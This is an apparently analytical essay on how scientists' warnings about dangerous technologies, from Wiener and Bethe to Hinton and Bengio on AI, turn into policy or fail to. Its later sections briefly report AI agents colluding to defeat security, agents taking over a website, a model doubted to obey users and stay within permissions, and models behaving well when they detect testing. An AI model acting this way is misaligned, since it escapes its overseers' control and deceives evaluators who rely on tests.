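During the Second World War, Wiener worked on predicting where an aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell reached it. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki confirmed Wiener's growing fear that such technology was dangerous in the hands of secretive armies and companies. When a Boeing engineer asked for one of his wartime papers for a missile project, Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* published his reply.

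In *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), Wiener refused an engineer's request for a paper, arguing that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He said he did not expect to publish anything more that might "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". But the government owned the paper, and Wiener told the engineer to ask for it there, admitting that his protest was "pro forma". He asked nothing of officials and left other scientists to decide for themselves. That April, a columnist in a socialist newspaper wrote in *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947) that the refusal was honourable but "of limited utility".

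Wiener's stand badly damaged his career, income and reputation, according to an article in *Technology and Society*. He avoided government and company money that might compromise his independence, and Steve Heims, in his introduction to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), says that most of Wiener's scientific colleagues came to see him as an eccentric at best. But his stand also made him famous. He wrote two best-sellers, and in 1964 the US government gave him the National Medal of Science.

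The military hardly needed Norbert Wiener. *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) describes how he left computing, which depended on military money, and turned to designing artificial limbs. His friend John von Neumann accepted government funding and built a computer at Princeton. Von Neumann's chief engineer was Julian Bigelow, Wiener's wartime collaborator, whom Wiener had recommended for the job.

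A refusal stops a project only if everybody else who could help also refuses. If n people could supply the missing knowledge, and each refuses independently with probability r, then

P(nobody supplies it) = rⁿ

If each possible supplier is independently 80% likely to refuse, the chance that all of them refuse is about 51% with three suppliers but only about 1% with 20. The scientists splicing genes in 1974 were closer to the three-supplier case, and their agreement to stop together made it more likely that all of them would. Wiener acted alone, and Boeing had another source for the paper it wanted.

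Triclot reports that Wiener considered withholding or destroying his work on automatic machines, but decided that others would soon reach the same results and might care less about the consequences. Instead, he tried to warn the people most likely to lose their jobs. In a 1949 letter to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, he said he had repeatedly tried to make contact about automation. The two men considered a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists, but never set one up.

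American defence spending fell from $81.5 billion in 1945 to $13.1 billion in 1947 (Stever 2002, *In War and Peace*). But President Truman had begun cutting the budget before Wiener's letter appeared, so austerity would explain any slowdown in missile work much better than the letter would. Wiener may have had more influence in India, where he met Nehru and urged the government to found technical institutes. Dyson credits this advice with helping India to become a centre of information technology. But India had already opened the first of its well-known institutes of technology in 1951, so Wiener was at most encouraging an existing policy.

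### Weizenbaum, Joy and the research they wanted to stop

Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, distinguishes between deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, and choosing, which takes judgement. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his conclusion that computers should never make important decisions because they will always lack compassion and wisdom. RAND's *A Computer and Its Man* notes that he also thought scientists should not do certain kinds of research at all.

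Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* was less of a sudden conversion than it may have seemed, because he had been worrying about computer scientists' responsibilities since at least 1965. He still lost friends over it, and according to doc.surf's page on the book, it separated him from other AI researchers, which he later said he took pride in. In an exchange with McCarthy and Weizenbaum, Benjamin Kuipers complained that "harsh and sometimes shrill" accusations against AI researchers had obscured the book's important concerns. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, treated the book as an argument about the limits of computers. Weizenbaum replied that he had set no limit on what computers could work out, and that he objected to what people might use them for.

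Other reviewers were kinder. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought even readers who were not alarmed could benefit from the book's challenge to sharpen their moral standards. Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book*, called it a mixture of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". Paul Berg had consulted the same Lederberg, a geneticist, before suspending his tumour-virus experiment. But Berg could postpone a particular experiment, and NIH could later write rules for others like it, whereas Weizenbaum objected to uses of computers in medicine, law, war and many other fields, and no agency was responsible for all of them.

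In January 1978 France barred its courts from basing judgments of people's behaviour on computer profiles. This was the rule closest to what he wanted, but he probably had no influence on it. Lawmakers were responding to a 1974 scandal over a plan to link government files, two years before his book came out. The book influenced readers long after the reviews stopped, and its German edition had reached its 15th printing by 2020 (Sarasin, 2022). Some of those readers may later have written rules for AI, but nobody has traced such a link.

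Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems when *Wired* published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) in April 2000. He dates his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things from individual atoms and molecules) could make humans an endangered species. He worried most that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, because a self-copying machine, unlike a bomb that explodes once, could spread out of control. He wanted scientists to give up research on the most dangerous possibilities.

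Markoff (2000) reported on the 20,000-word essay before the magazine went on sale, describing Joy as breaking with a usually optimistic industry. Joy does not seem to have suffered for it, since he still held his post that October, when Dixon (2000) wrote about him in *Manifest Technology*. He was known for his work in software, so he was mostly asking people in other fields to give up their work.

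Kurzweil, whose ideas had alarmed Joy, became the most prominent expert to oppose him. In *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), he argued that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight would be better than giving them up. Governments found this position much easier to accept because they hoped for new medicines and industries. President Clinton had proposed a national nanotechnology programme in January 2000, and in December 2003 President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years.

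The same law called for a study of how to develop nanotechnology responsibly, including whether self-replicating machines needed standards or guidelines. Joy had done more than anyone to publicise the danger of such machines, so the clause is some evidence of his influence. It is equally good evidence of Kurzweil's, because he had long favoured oversight and had testified to the House science committee that April. Whoever influenced the clause, Congress still funded more nanotechnology research.

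### Bethe's appeal and the 1996 test ban

Bethe had designed nuclear weapons and worked for decades to limit them. In 1995, aged 88, he wrote of his relief that nobody had used one since World War II and his horror that governments had built tens of thousands. In *Letter from Nobel Laureate*, he called on scientists everywhere to "cease and desist from work creating, developing, improving and manufacturing further nuclear weapons". He told them they could influence events by withholding their skills, even if governments could not agree to stop.

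The appeal was a bold step for the Federation of American Scientists. According to its *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995), the organisation had never made such a request in its 50 years, partly because asking colleagues to stop implies criticism of those who carry on. Glenn Seaborg, Victor Weisskopf and other veterans of the wartime project endorsed the appeal. The federation released it on 25 July at a Pugwash conference in Hiroshima, and the Pugwash Council also supported it. Bethe had little to lose, since he was long past needing a job in a weapons laboratory. He had supported a test ban since the 1950s, so he was extending his old position more than reversing it. He did not want to abolish nuclear weapons, and told The Christian Science Monitor that 50 would be enough to deter rogue nations.

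On 11 August, 17 days after the release, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small. He signed one in September 1996. But the policy was much older than the appeal. A 1992 law had suspended American tests for nine months, allowed up to 15 after that, and required testing to end by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped.

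According to *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019), the weapons laboratories and their British partners asked for all 15 tests in the spring of 1993. The Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, surprised her staff by not agreeing at once. She invited several outsiders to question the laboratories' case, including von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired weapons expert. Both doubted that there were good technical reasons for the tests. O'Leary decided against testing, and Clinton supported her over the objections of the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

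By the time of Bethe's appeal, countries had also agreed, in May 1995, to finish a test ban treaty by 1996. The appeal therefore cannot have put the treaty on the agenda, and at most it could have influenced the decision to forbid even very small explosions. In his *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* (Clinton, 1995), Clinton thanked his officials for a review lasting several months, and in a written statement he cited assurances from the directors of the weapons laboratories. He also had technical advice available from *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), which had just examined whether small tests would add much to confidence in the existing weapons. Richard Garwin worked on that study and had also endorsed Bethe's appeal. If the appeal's supporters influenced Clinton, they probably did so more through technical advice like this than through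 a moral appeal.

The laboratories also gained from the treaty. Von Hippel recalls that one director told O'Leary, in effect, that the laboratories could accept an end to testing if they received as much money for not testing. The White House later protected a weapons budget of at least $3.6 billion a year, which paid for giant lasers and supercomputers to study existing weapons without exploding them. Critics called it a payoff to the laboratories, according to Physics Today (1997). Although Bethe had asked weapons scientists to withhold their skills, the government won their acceptance of the treaty partly by paying them to stay at the laboratories.

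Bethe accepted this programme as a way to maintain existing weapons, but not to design new ones. In an April 1997 letter, he asked Clinton to stop funding all work on new types of nuclear weapon, including computer simulations and even "creative thought", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Prominent Physicist Urges US Ban on New Nuclear Weapons* (1997). This request was far more specific, and Clinton had the power to grant it. Goodwin (1997) reported that Clinton had read the letter and asked the Pentagon, the Energy Department and independent experts how to respond.

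In August 1999, Bethe and other physicists urged senators to ratify the test ban treaty, according to Physics World's *Physicists call on Senate to ratify treaty* (1999). The Senate rejected it that autumn, with 50 of its 54 Republicans voting against. In 2000 the Senate passed a bill that ordered a study of low-yield nuclear weapons and let the laboratories do limited research for it, according to Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Weekly FLASH Update 20 June, 2000* (2000). Some scientists may have left weapons work, or never started it, because of Bethe, but nobody counted them.

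### Muller's temperature study

Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, was an expert who doubted the evidence for a danger, not one who had helped to create a dangerous technology. He thought earlier studies of global warming had serious flaws, and he and his daughter Elizabeth founded the Berkeley Earth project to check those studies.

A team of about a dozen scientists analysed 14.4 million temperature readings taken on land, according to NCSE's *A converted skeptic*. The team tested the sceptics' main objections: that growing cities had warmed the thermometers, that many weather stations were poor, and that earlier researchers had selected or adjusted their data in misleading ways. It then compared the temperature record with possible causes, including the sun, volcanoes and carbon dioxide. The best match was roughly

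temperature = a + b × log(CO₂) − c × volcanic dust

where a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the record. The logarithm means that each doubling of carbon dioxide adds the same amount of warming. Volcanic dust accounted for brief cold spells, and changes in the sun explained very little.

*The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (Muller, 2012), published in *The New York Times*, reported that the land had warmed by 2.5°F (1.4°C) in 250 years and that humans were "almost entirely the cause". The evidence for the warming was stronger than the evidence for its cause. As Muller acknowledged, the close match between the carbon dioxide and temperature curves did not prove that one caused the other, but any other explanation would now have to match the temperature record at least as well.

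Muller's change of mind made news because of his past. The Charles Koch Charitable Foundation, whose founder had backed groups that denied climate change, had paid for much of the project, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Prominent climate change denier now admits he was wrong*. Muller therefore risked disappointing a funder as well as his former allies, though there is little sign that his career suffered. But hundreds of climate scientists had reached similar conclusions years earlier. His claim went further than the UN climate panel's 2007 report, which attributed only most of the recent warming to humans, according to Scientific American's *New Beginning for the Climate Change Discussion*. Still, officials who trusted the panel already had enough evidence to act, and officials who didn't trust it could point out that Muller's team had not yet published its papers.

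Muller asked for no particular policy and ended his article by calling agreement on "what can and should be done" the difficult part. Congress did not pass a limit on carbon dioxide in the next few years. The Environmental Protection Agency did regulate power plants, but it had proposed its first carbon limits for new ones in March 2012, four months before Muller's article, under powers that the Supreme Court had confirmed in 2007. Muller had already told a House committee in 2011 that his early results agreed with those of other scientists, so lack of access does not explain why his change of mind had little effect. By then the two parties were so divided over climate policy that one more temperature study, even by a convert, was unlikely to bring them together.

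### Where the five efforts stopped

All five men got past the first of the four steps from notice to enforcement. The table shows how far each got after that.

| Speaker | Access to officials | What officials did | Main obstacle | Possible slow influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1947 | Little in the US, more in India | No known limit on missile work | Others could do the work | Technical education in India |
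| Weizenbaum, 1976 | None known | No known rule | No single body in charge | Decades of readers |
| Bethe, 1995 | The president read his 1997 letter | Signed a test ban planned before his appeal | Senate opposition, and support for the laboratories | Ban on very small tests, and private career choices |
| Joy, 2000 | None known | Funded nanotechnology and ordered a study | Hope of medical and economic benefits | The study's questions about self-replication |
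| Muller, 2012 | Testified to Congress in 2011 | Continued rules already under way | Party division | Minds of individual sceptics |

Wiener gave up far more than the biologists who abandoned mirror bacteria, so personal sacrifice does not separate these cases from the successes. The biologists had few possible replacements, and funders could refuse to pay any who came forward. Bethe had very little labour left to withdraw, and neither he nor Wiener could withdraw anyone else's.

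Having someone with the power to act matters a great deal, but Bethe's and Muller's cases show that it is not enough. Clinton could have stopped funding new weapon designs, and Congress could have limited carbon dioxide. The ozone negotiators also faced powerful opponents, but DuPont came to believe it could sell substitutes, and new measurements over Antarctica changed the debate. Muller's measurements mostly confirmed what other scientists had already found, and they gave oil and coal companies no new product to sell.

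Wiener, Weizenbaum and Joy never got far enough to find out whether politicians would agree with them. Officials may also have been right to do little. Nobody has yet built the self-copying nanomachines that Joy feared, and if governments had given up nanotechnology in 2000, they might have lost useful research without preventing any disaster.

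## What happens when a warning comes without a concrete proposal

In May 2023, days after news broke that he had left Google, Geoffrey Hinton told the Guardian, "I'm not a policy guy," according to Fortune (2023). He envied climate scientists, who could at least tell people to stop burning carbon. The Associated Press' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* quotes him telling an MIT conference that week, "I wish I had a nice simple solution I could push, but I don't." He wasn't sure a solution existed.

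A warning without a concrete proposal can be honest, but it leaves officials to work out what to do. Norbert Wiener and Richard Muller asked officials for nothing specific, and little followed. But other scientists made precise requests and were also unsuccessful, so the lack of a proposal cannot fully explain why a warning fails.

### What a concrete proposal contains

A concrete proposal specifies who has the authority to act, what they should do, by when, and how others can check that they did it. Each omission gives people a different excuse for doing nothing. If nobody in particular has to act, every agency can assume the job belongs to another. If the act is vague, such as "make AI safe", a company can claim to have done it already. Without a date, a minister can agree and leave the work to a successor. And if nobody can check, those who comply will worry about losing ground to those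 who cheat.

The statement "Governments must take the risks of AI seriously" contains at most one of the four elements. A more concrete proposal, invented here as an example, is "From 1 January, no company may release an advanced model in Britain until the AI Security Institute has tested it and published the results." This may be a bad idea, and Parliament would first have to give the institute the power to block a release. But a minister can accept or reject it, and a journalist can check in February whether it was carried out.

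### Kingdon on problems, solutions and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why some issues reach the point of decision in Washington while others never do. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he did 247 interviews over four years with people working on health and transport policy. He concluded that three processes run largely separately. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster or an alarming statistic. Specialists develop solutions and argue about cost and feasibility, sometimes for years before anybody powerful is interested. Elections, appointments and shifts in public mood change what is politically possible. A large policy change becomes likely when somebody brings a problem, a solution and a political opportunity together during what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows often close quickly, sometimes because nobody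 has a workable proposal ready.

One of his examples is federal money for public transport in American cities. Its supporters recommended it first as a cure for traffic jams, then for air pollution, and later as a way to save energy, depending on which problem was worrying politicians at the time.

Kingdon also distinguished the subjects officials are paying attention to from the much shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. A problem can get attention without a solution, but it rarely stays on the shorter list for long without one. Presidents and other prominent people had the most influence over which subjects came up, while little-known specialists had more influence over the options. If he is right, a famous scientist with a frightening message can help put a subject on the agenda, but what officials then do will depend heavily on whose proposals are already written.

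The theory is easier to apply afterwards than beforehand, because when a bill fails, an analyst can nearly always conclude that the politics weren't ready. It is most useful for the narrower question of where the details of a policy came from and how old they were.

### Research on frightening messages

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which describes how individuals respond to a frightening message. They first judge how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it frightens them, they judge whether the remedy works and whether they could carry it out. People who are satisfied on both points tend to act against the danger, while the others tend to manage their fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever raised it.

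*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. The effect was 0.43 when the message also assured people that the remedy worked or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 when it didn't. With that assurance, the average person who received a frightening message was closer to the intended attitude, intention or behaviour than about 67% of the comparison group, compared with about 58% without it.

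The difference comes from comparing separate studies, which may have varied in other ways, so the remedy may not explain all of it. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no sign that frightening messages backfire, even without a remedy. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were more pessimistic in *Threatening Communication*, which used only the few experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured behaviour. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour, by 0.31 standard deviations, only among people who had good reason to think they could do something about the threat.

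Most of this research concerns smoking, vaccination and other matters that people can deal with themselves. A minister who is warned about AI has no response as simple as a smoker's throwing away a packet of cigarettes. Still, an official who is alarmed but sees no step within her legal powers is in much the position that Witte describes, and she may well turn to a problem she can do something about. Nobody seems to have tested this on officials directly.

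### The AI statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, governments were to impose the pause. The proposal was specific about who should do what and when. Its signers said the pause should be verifiable but did not explain how anyone would verify it. Even an honest company might have struggled to comply, because it is hard to know how powerful a model will be before training it.

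Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 prominent signatories to the call for a pause, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. Hinton had not signed and told Reuters in May that a pause was "utterly unrealistic".

In April, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law cited the letter when they called for a world summit on advanced AI. They disagreed with some of its more alarming claims but accepted that the subject needed urgent attention. They named the letter as a reason for their call, which is fairly good evidence that it influenced the political agenda, though it was Britain that eventually organised a summit.

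The one-sentence statement that Hinton and Bengio signed on 30 May called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposed no specific measures. That September, Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament, then recommended the EU's own AI law and an international panel of experts like the one on climate change. The Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This is close to what Kingdon would predict, because a warning with no plan attached made a plan that officials already had seem more urgent. ChatGPT's popularity had also done much to make the law urgent.

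Hinton soon followed his warning with a specific request. In October 2023, he, Bengio and other researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. An auditor could check a company's spending much more easily than its intentions. But the researchers couldn't force companies to agree, and no government has made the figure a legal requirement.

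### A California bill that failed and partly came back

Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, contained the concrete requirements that the extinction statement lacked. It would have applied to models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators.

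Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it would impose strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He had a point, since a small model controlling a power station may be more dangerous than a large one writing poetry. But the bill was aimed mainly at dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and these depend less on where a company uses its model. Many technology companies had also opposed the bill, which probably made the objection easier to accept.

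Newsom then asked a group of researchers for advice. They reported in June 2025, and that September he signed a milder law, SB 53. Large developers now have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They face penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law has all four elements but is much less demanding, since companies mostly have to disclose what they are doing. Wiener got it passed by asking for less, though his proposal was just as precise. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

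Two years after the veto, Newsom adopted some of what he had rejected. On 9 September 2026 he signed SB 813, which sets criteria for choosing independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Nine days later he ordered state agencies to speed up independent oversight and work towards an AI "kill switch". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill.

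Newsom's stated reasons for the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) are that people have apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI, and that AI agents have worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security. The order also credits the researchers he consulted in 2024. Hinton had proposed shutdown mechanisms to US senators two days before the order, but SB 1047 had already included a shutdown requirement in 2024 and is the more likely source of the idea. Hinton and Bengio may still have helped indirectly, because their support in 2024 had made the bill better known.

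Xinhua reports that the state has until 1 January 2029 to set up the register, and only after that will unregistered people be barred from carrying out the audits it covers. The order was meant to speed up the process, and on 23 September Newsom announced the experts who would help carry it out. But in November the state was still publishing its "next steps" on mandatory standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

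### From a statement on superintelligence to a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would end only when scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The signers specified what should be prohibited, but not who would enforce the prohibition or how anyone would detect a violation.

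Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar supplied those details 11 months later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Under the bill, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules, and companies would have to pause advanced development until the rules were in force. They would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor leading systems throughout their existence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* calls "the corporate death penalty".

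A bill to ban superintelligence has to define it, a difficulty that a short statement could avoid. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. By late 2026, AI models matched or beat most people at a fairly broad range of tasks, so a court could decide that the permanent ban covered products already on sale. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, but a company would want to know exactly what it banned before spending a billion dollars.

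The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, points out that Republicans controlled Congress and that members had failed to agree even on weaker rules. The day before the bill appeared, Trump, who could veto it, told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The bill's precision could not make up for his opposition. It may still be useful later, as SB 1047 was, if a future Congress wants something already drafted.

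### Hinton's comparison with new drugs

By October 2026 Hinton did have a proposal. On the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, he said AI should meet at least the standard set for drugs, which companies cannot sell until they persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He said this takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report.

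Hinton does not seem to have invented the idea. According to Huxiu, it came up at the private Senate briefing in September, and he found it convincing. Bengio had also asked the UN Security Council for something similar, and Sanders had already put federal approval into his bill. So Hinton was using his fame to support a proposal that others had worked on, which may be a better use of it than trying to design a regulator himself.

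Of the four elements, the proposal has a clear act and time, since companies would have to prove safety before release. The actor is less clear, because no American agency has the FDA's powers over AI. *Pioneiro da IA diz que mundo estaria melhor sem inteligência artificial* (Antonelli, 2026) reports that a month later Hinton was calling for international regulators, which would take even longer to create.

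Checking compliance is the hardest part. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, and count how many in each group recover or fall ill. Nobody has an equally accepted test of whether an AI system would escape human control. Unlike a drug, a model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested.

Approval before release could also come too late, if Hinton is right about when the risk begins. Asked in the same interview whether an unreleased model could get out, he said that a stored file does nothing by itself, and that the risk begins when a company runs the model to test it. Bengio's version, which also requires proof before training, would cover this testing, but a regulator would then have to judge a model that does not yet exist.

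No government had adopted the proposal by early December. Hinton told his interviewer that the world might have only a year or two to prepare. According to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, he warned in November that it might take a serious incident before anyone regulates AI properly.

### The older requests compared

The table applies the same four elements to the earlier cases. It records what the scientists asked for and leaves out details that officials added later.

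| Request | Who should act | What they should do | When | How to check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues, 1945 | US government | Demonstrate the atomic bomb | Before using it on Japan | Foreign witnesses would attend | Officials refused |
| Wiener, 1947 | Nobody in office | Nothing specific | No date | None | No known rule |
| Fermi and Rabi, 1949 | President Truman | Renounce the hydrogen bomb and invite others to join | Before development began | Detect foreign tests from a distance | Truman ordered the work |
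| Adamskii and Sakharov, 1963 | Khrushchev | Accept a ban that left out underground tests | During that year's talks | Detect tests from outside the country | Treaty within months |
| Berg and colleagues, 1974 | Biologists and NIH | Postpone two types of experiment and set up a committee | At once, with a meeting in early 1975 | Left to colleagues | Moratorium, then guidelines |
| Rowland and Molina, 1974 | Nobody named | Stop releasing CFCs | No date | None | US aerosol ban, 1978 |
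| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Nobody named | Keep computers out of work that needs human judgement | No date | None | No known rule |
| Bethe, 1995 | Weapons scientists everywhere | Stop developing and making nuclear weapons | At once | None | No measured effect |
| Bethe, 1997 | President Clinton | Stop funding new weapon designs | No date | None given | Clinton asked for advice |
| Joy, 2000 | Scientists in general | Give up the most dangerous research | No date | Inspections and a code of conduct, in outline | More money for nanotechnology |
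| Muller, 2012 | Nobody named | Nothing specific | No date | None | Existing rules continued |
| Mirror-life biologists, 2024 | Funders and governments | Refuse to fund or permit mirror bacteria | At once | Monitor purchases of key ingredients | Some funders refused, and a US funding ban followed |

Four of the requests contained all four elements. Two succeeded and two failed. Khrushchev accepted a partial test ban and funders turned away from mirror bacteria, while American officials rejected the demonstration of the bomb and the pledge on hydrogen weapons. Fermi and Rabi had proposed the pledge to the one person who could grant it, but he decided that the Soviet Union was too dangerous.

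Most of the vaguer requests produced no results, but the warning about CFCs was a major exception. Rowland and Molina did not say who should act. The Natural Resources Defense Council then petitioned a particular agency, and federal agencies wrote the rules. So a scientist doesn't have to write the proposal, as long as someone else does and an agency has the power to act on it.

Any enforceable rule has to say who must do what, so every warning that leads to a rule acquires these details at some point. Warnings differ in who writes the details, how long that takes and how much of the original concern survives. Berg and his colleagues got their committee in under three months, while the CFC warning took about four years to produce a ban on CFC sprays.

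The comparison may also make concrete proposals look more effective than they are. Scientists are more likely to write a precise request when they already know of an official who might grant it. Berg could write to NIH, but Weizenbaum had no equivalent agency to approach. A receptive agency could therefore make a request both more precise and more likely to succeed, and 12 cases are too few to separate the agency's effect from that of the proposal.

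### Who writes the plan if the scientists don't

Companies are well placed to fill the gap, because they know the technology and can make promises without waiting for a law. In July 2023, two months after Hinton's admission, seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models, partly with outside experts, before releasing them. That month OpenAI also promised that a fifth of the computing power it had secured would go to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following May, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible had never received it.

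Several companies later said they would stop if their models became too dangerous. Sanders's office lists such promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. That is too harsh in at least one case, since IT之家 reports that OpenAI shelved its newest model in autumn 2026 after tests raised doubts about whether it would obey users and stay within its permissions. But OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and could reverse its decision at any time.

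Hinton told his interviewer that large AI companies generally say they favour sensible regulation but dislike it once it becomes specific. OpenAI's record in California fits that description only partly. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported the two auditing bills of 2026. Xinhua reports that it also called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the bills because it feared a separate Californian system. A company may sincerely want regulation and still prefer one national rule that it helped to write to 50 state rules written without its help.

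Congress faces a similar choice. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson was talking of a "partnership" with AI companies, according to Gold and Wu. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. If only companies supply detailed text, tired legislators may well adopt it.

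Politicians also respond to such warnings with measures that suit their existing aims. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed a law protecting the public from AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens its findings with warnings from "leading experts and industry leaders" about catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio had not made data centres their main request, but many voters disliked the centres for other reasons, including their effect on the environment. A halt to construction would be easy to check because data centres are too large to hide, but it would leave companies free to train more dangerous models in the ones they already have.

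The bill cites the warnings, which is some evidence that they influenced Sanders, but the bill is a public justification and he had worried about workers and billionaires for decades. It is clearer evidence that scientists have little control over how a warning is used once they have given it, since supporters can attach it to almost any measure that sounds protective.

Sometimes nobody supplies a proposal in time. Irwin (2026) noted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was still on its summer break in early September 2026, when Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that May. Senators came back ten days later, with the midterm elections less than two months away. That is hardly enough time to design a new department, though it is enough to pass a bill that most members already accept.

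### The case for staying vague

Scientists can defend a vague warning on the grounds that more people will sign it. The sentence on extinction attracted company heads as well as Hinton, who had refused to support the pause. Suppose that 1,000 experts are worried about a technology, and that each clause of a proposal is acceptable to 80% of them, independently of the other clauses. The number who will accept all of a proposal with k clauses is then

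signers = 1,000 × 0.8ᵏ

which gives 800 for one clause, 410 for four and 107 for ten. In practice the same people tend to object to several clauses, so the losses would be smaller, but they are real. Bannon and Rice could both sign a few lines about superintelligence. When Sanders published a full bill, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised him for raising the subject but wanted a "more measured approach".

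Broad agreement is most useful at the beginning, when officials are deciding whether a danger is real or just one professor's worry. Later it can mislead them. The company heads and professors who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction did not want the same policies, and a politician who assumed they did would have discovered the disagreement as soon as she drafted a proposal. Sanders at least learned something he needed to know from Steinhauser's doubts.

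The other defence is that scientists should keep to what they know. An expert in neural networks may not know how to write a liability law, and a clumsy proposal can discredit a sound warning. Critics of the 2023 letter could argue about whether a six-month pause was feasible without addressing whether its signers were right about the danger. But declining to propose an alternative usually helps whatever policy is already under way. Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers disclaimed any special competence in military matters in the same 1945 report that endorsed using the atomic bomb.

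Scientists can also contribute details that lawyers cannot, such as which experiments come before the dangerous one, which ingredients are scarce and what a convincing safety test would have to measure. The mirror-life biologists used this kind of knowledge when they suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. Lawyers and officials could then work out who should keep the records.

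A request can be concrete without containing a solution. In 1974, Berg and his colleagues did not know how dangerous gene-splicing was or how to make it safe, but they still asked for a postponement, a committee and a meeting. Hinton could have made a similar request in May 2023 without knowing how to control a superintelligent machine. He could have asked a particular government to give a particular body the power to inspect the largest models, and to report its findings publicly by a fixed date.
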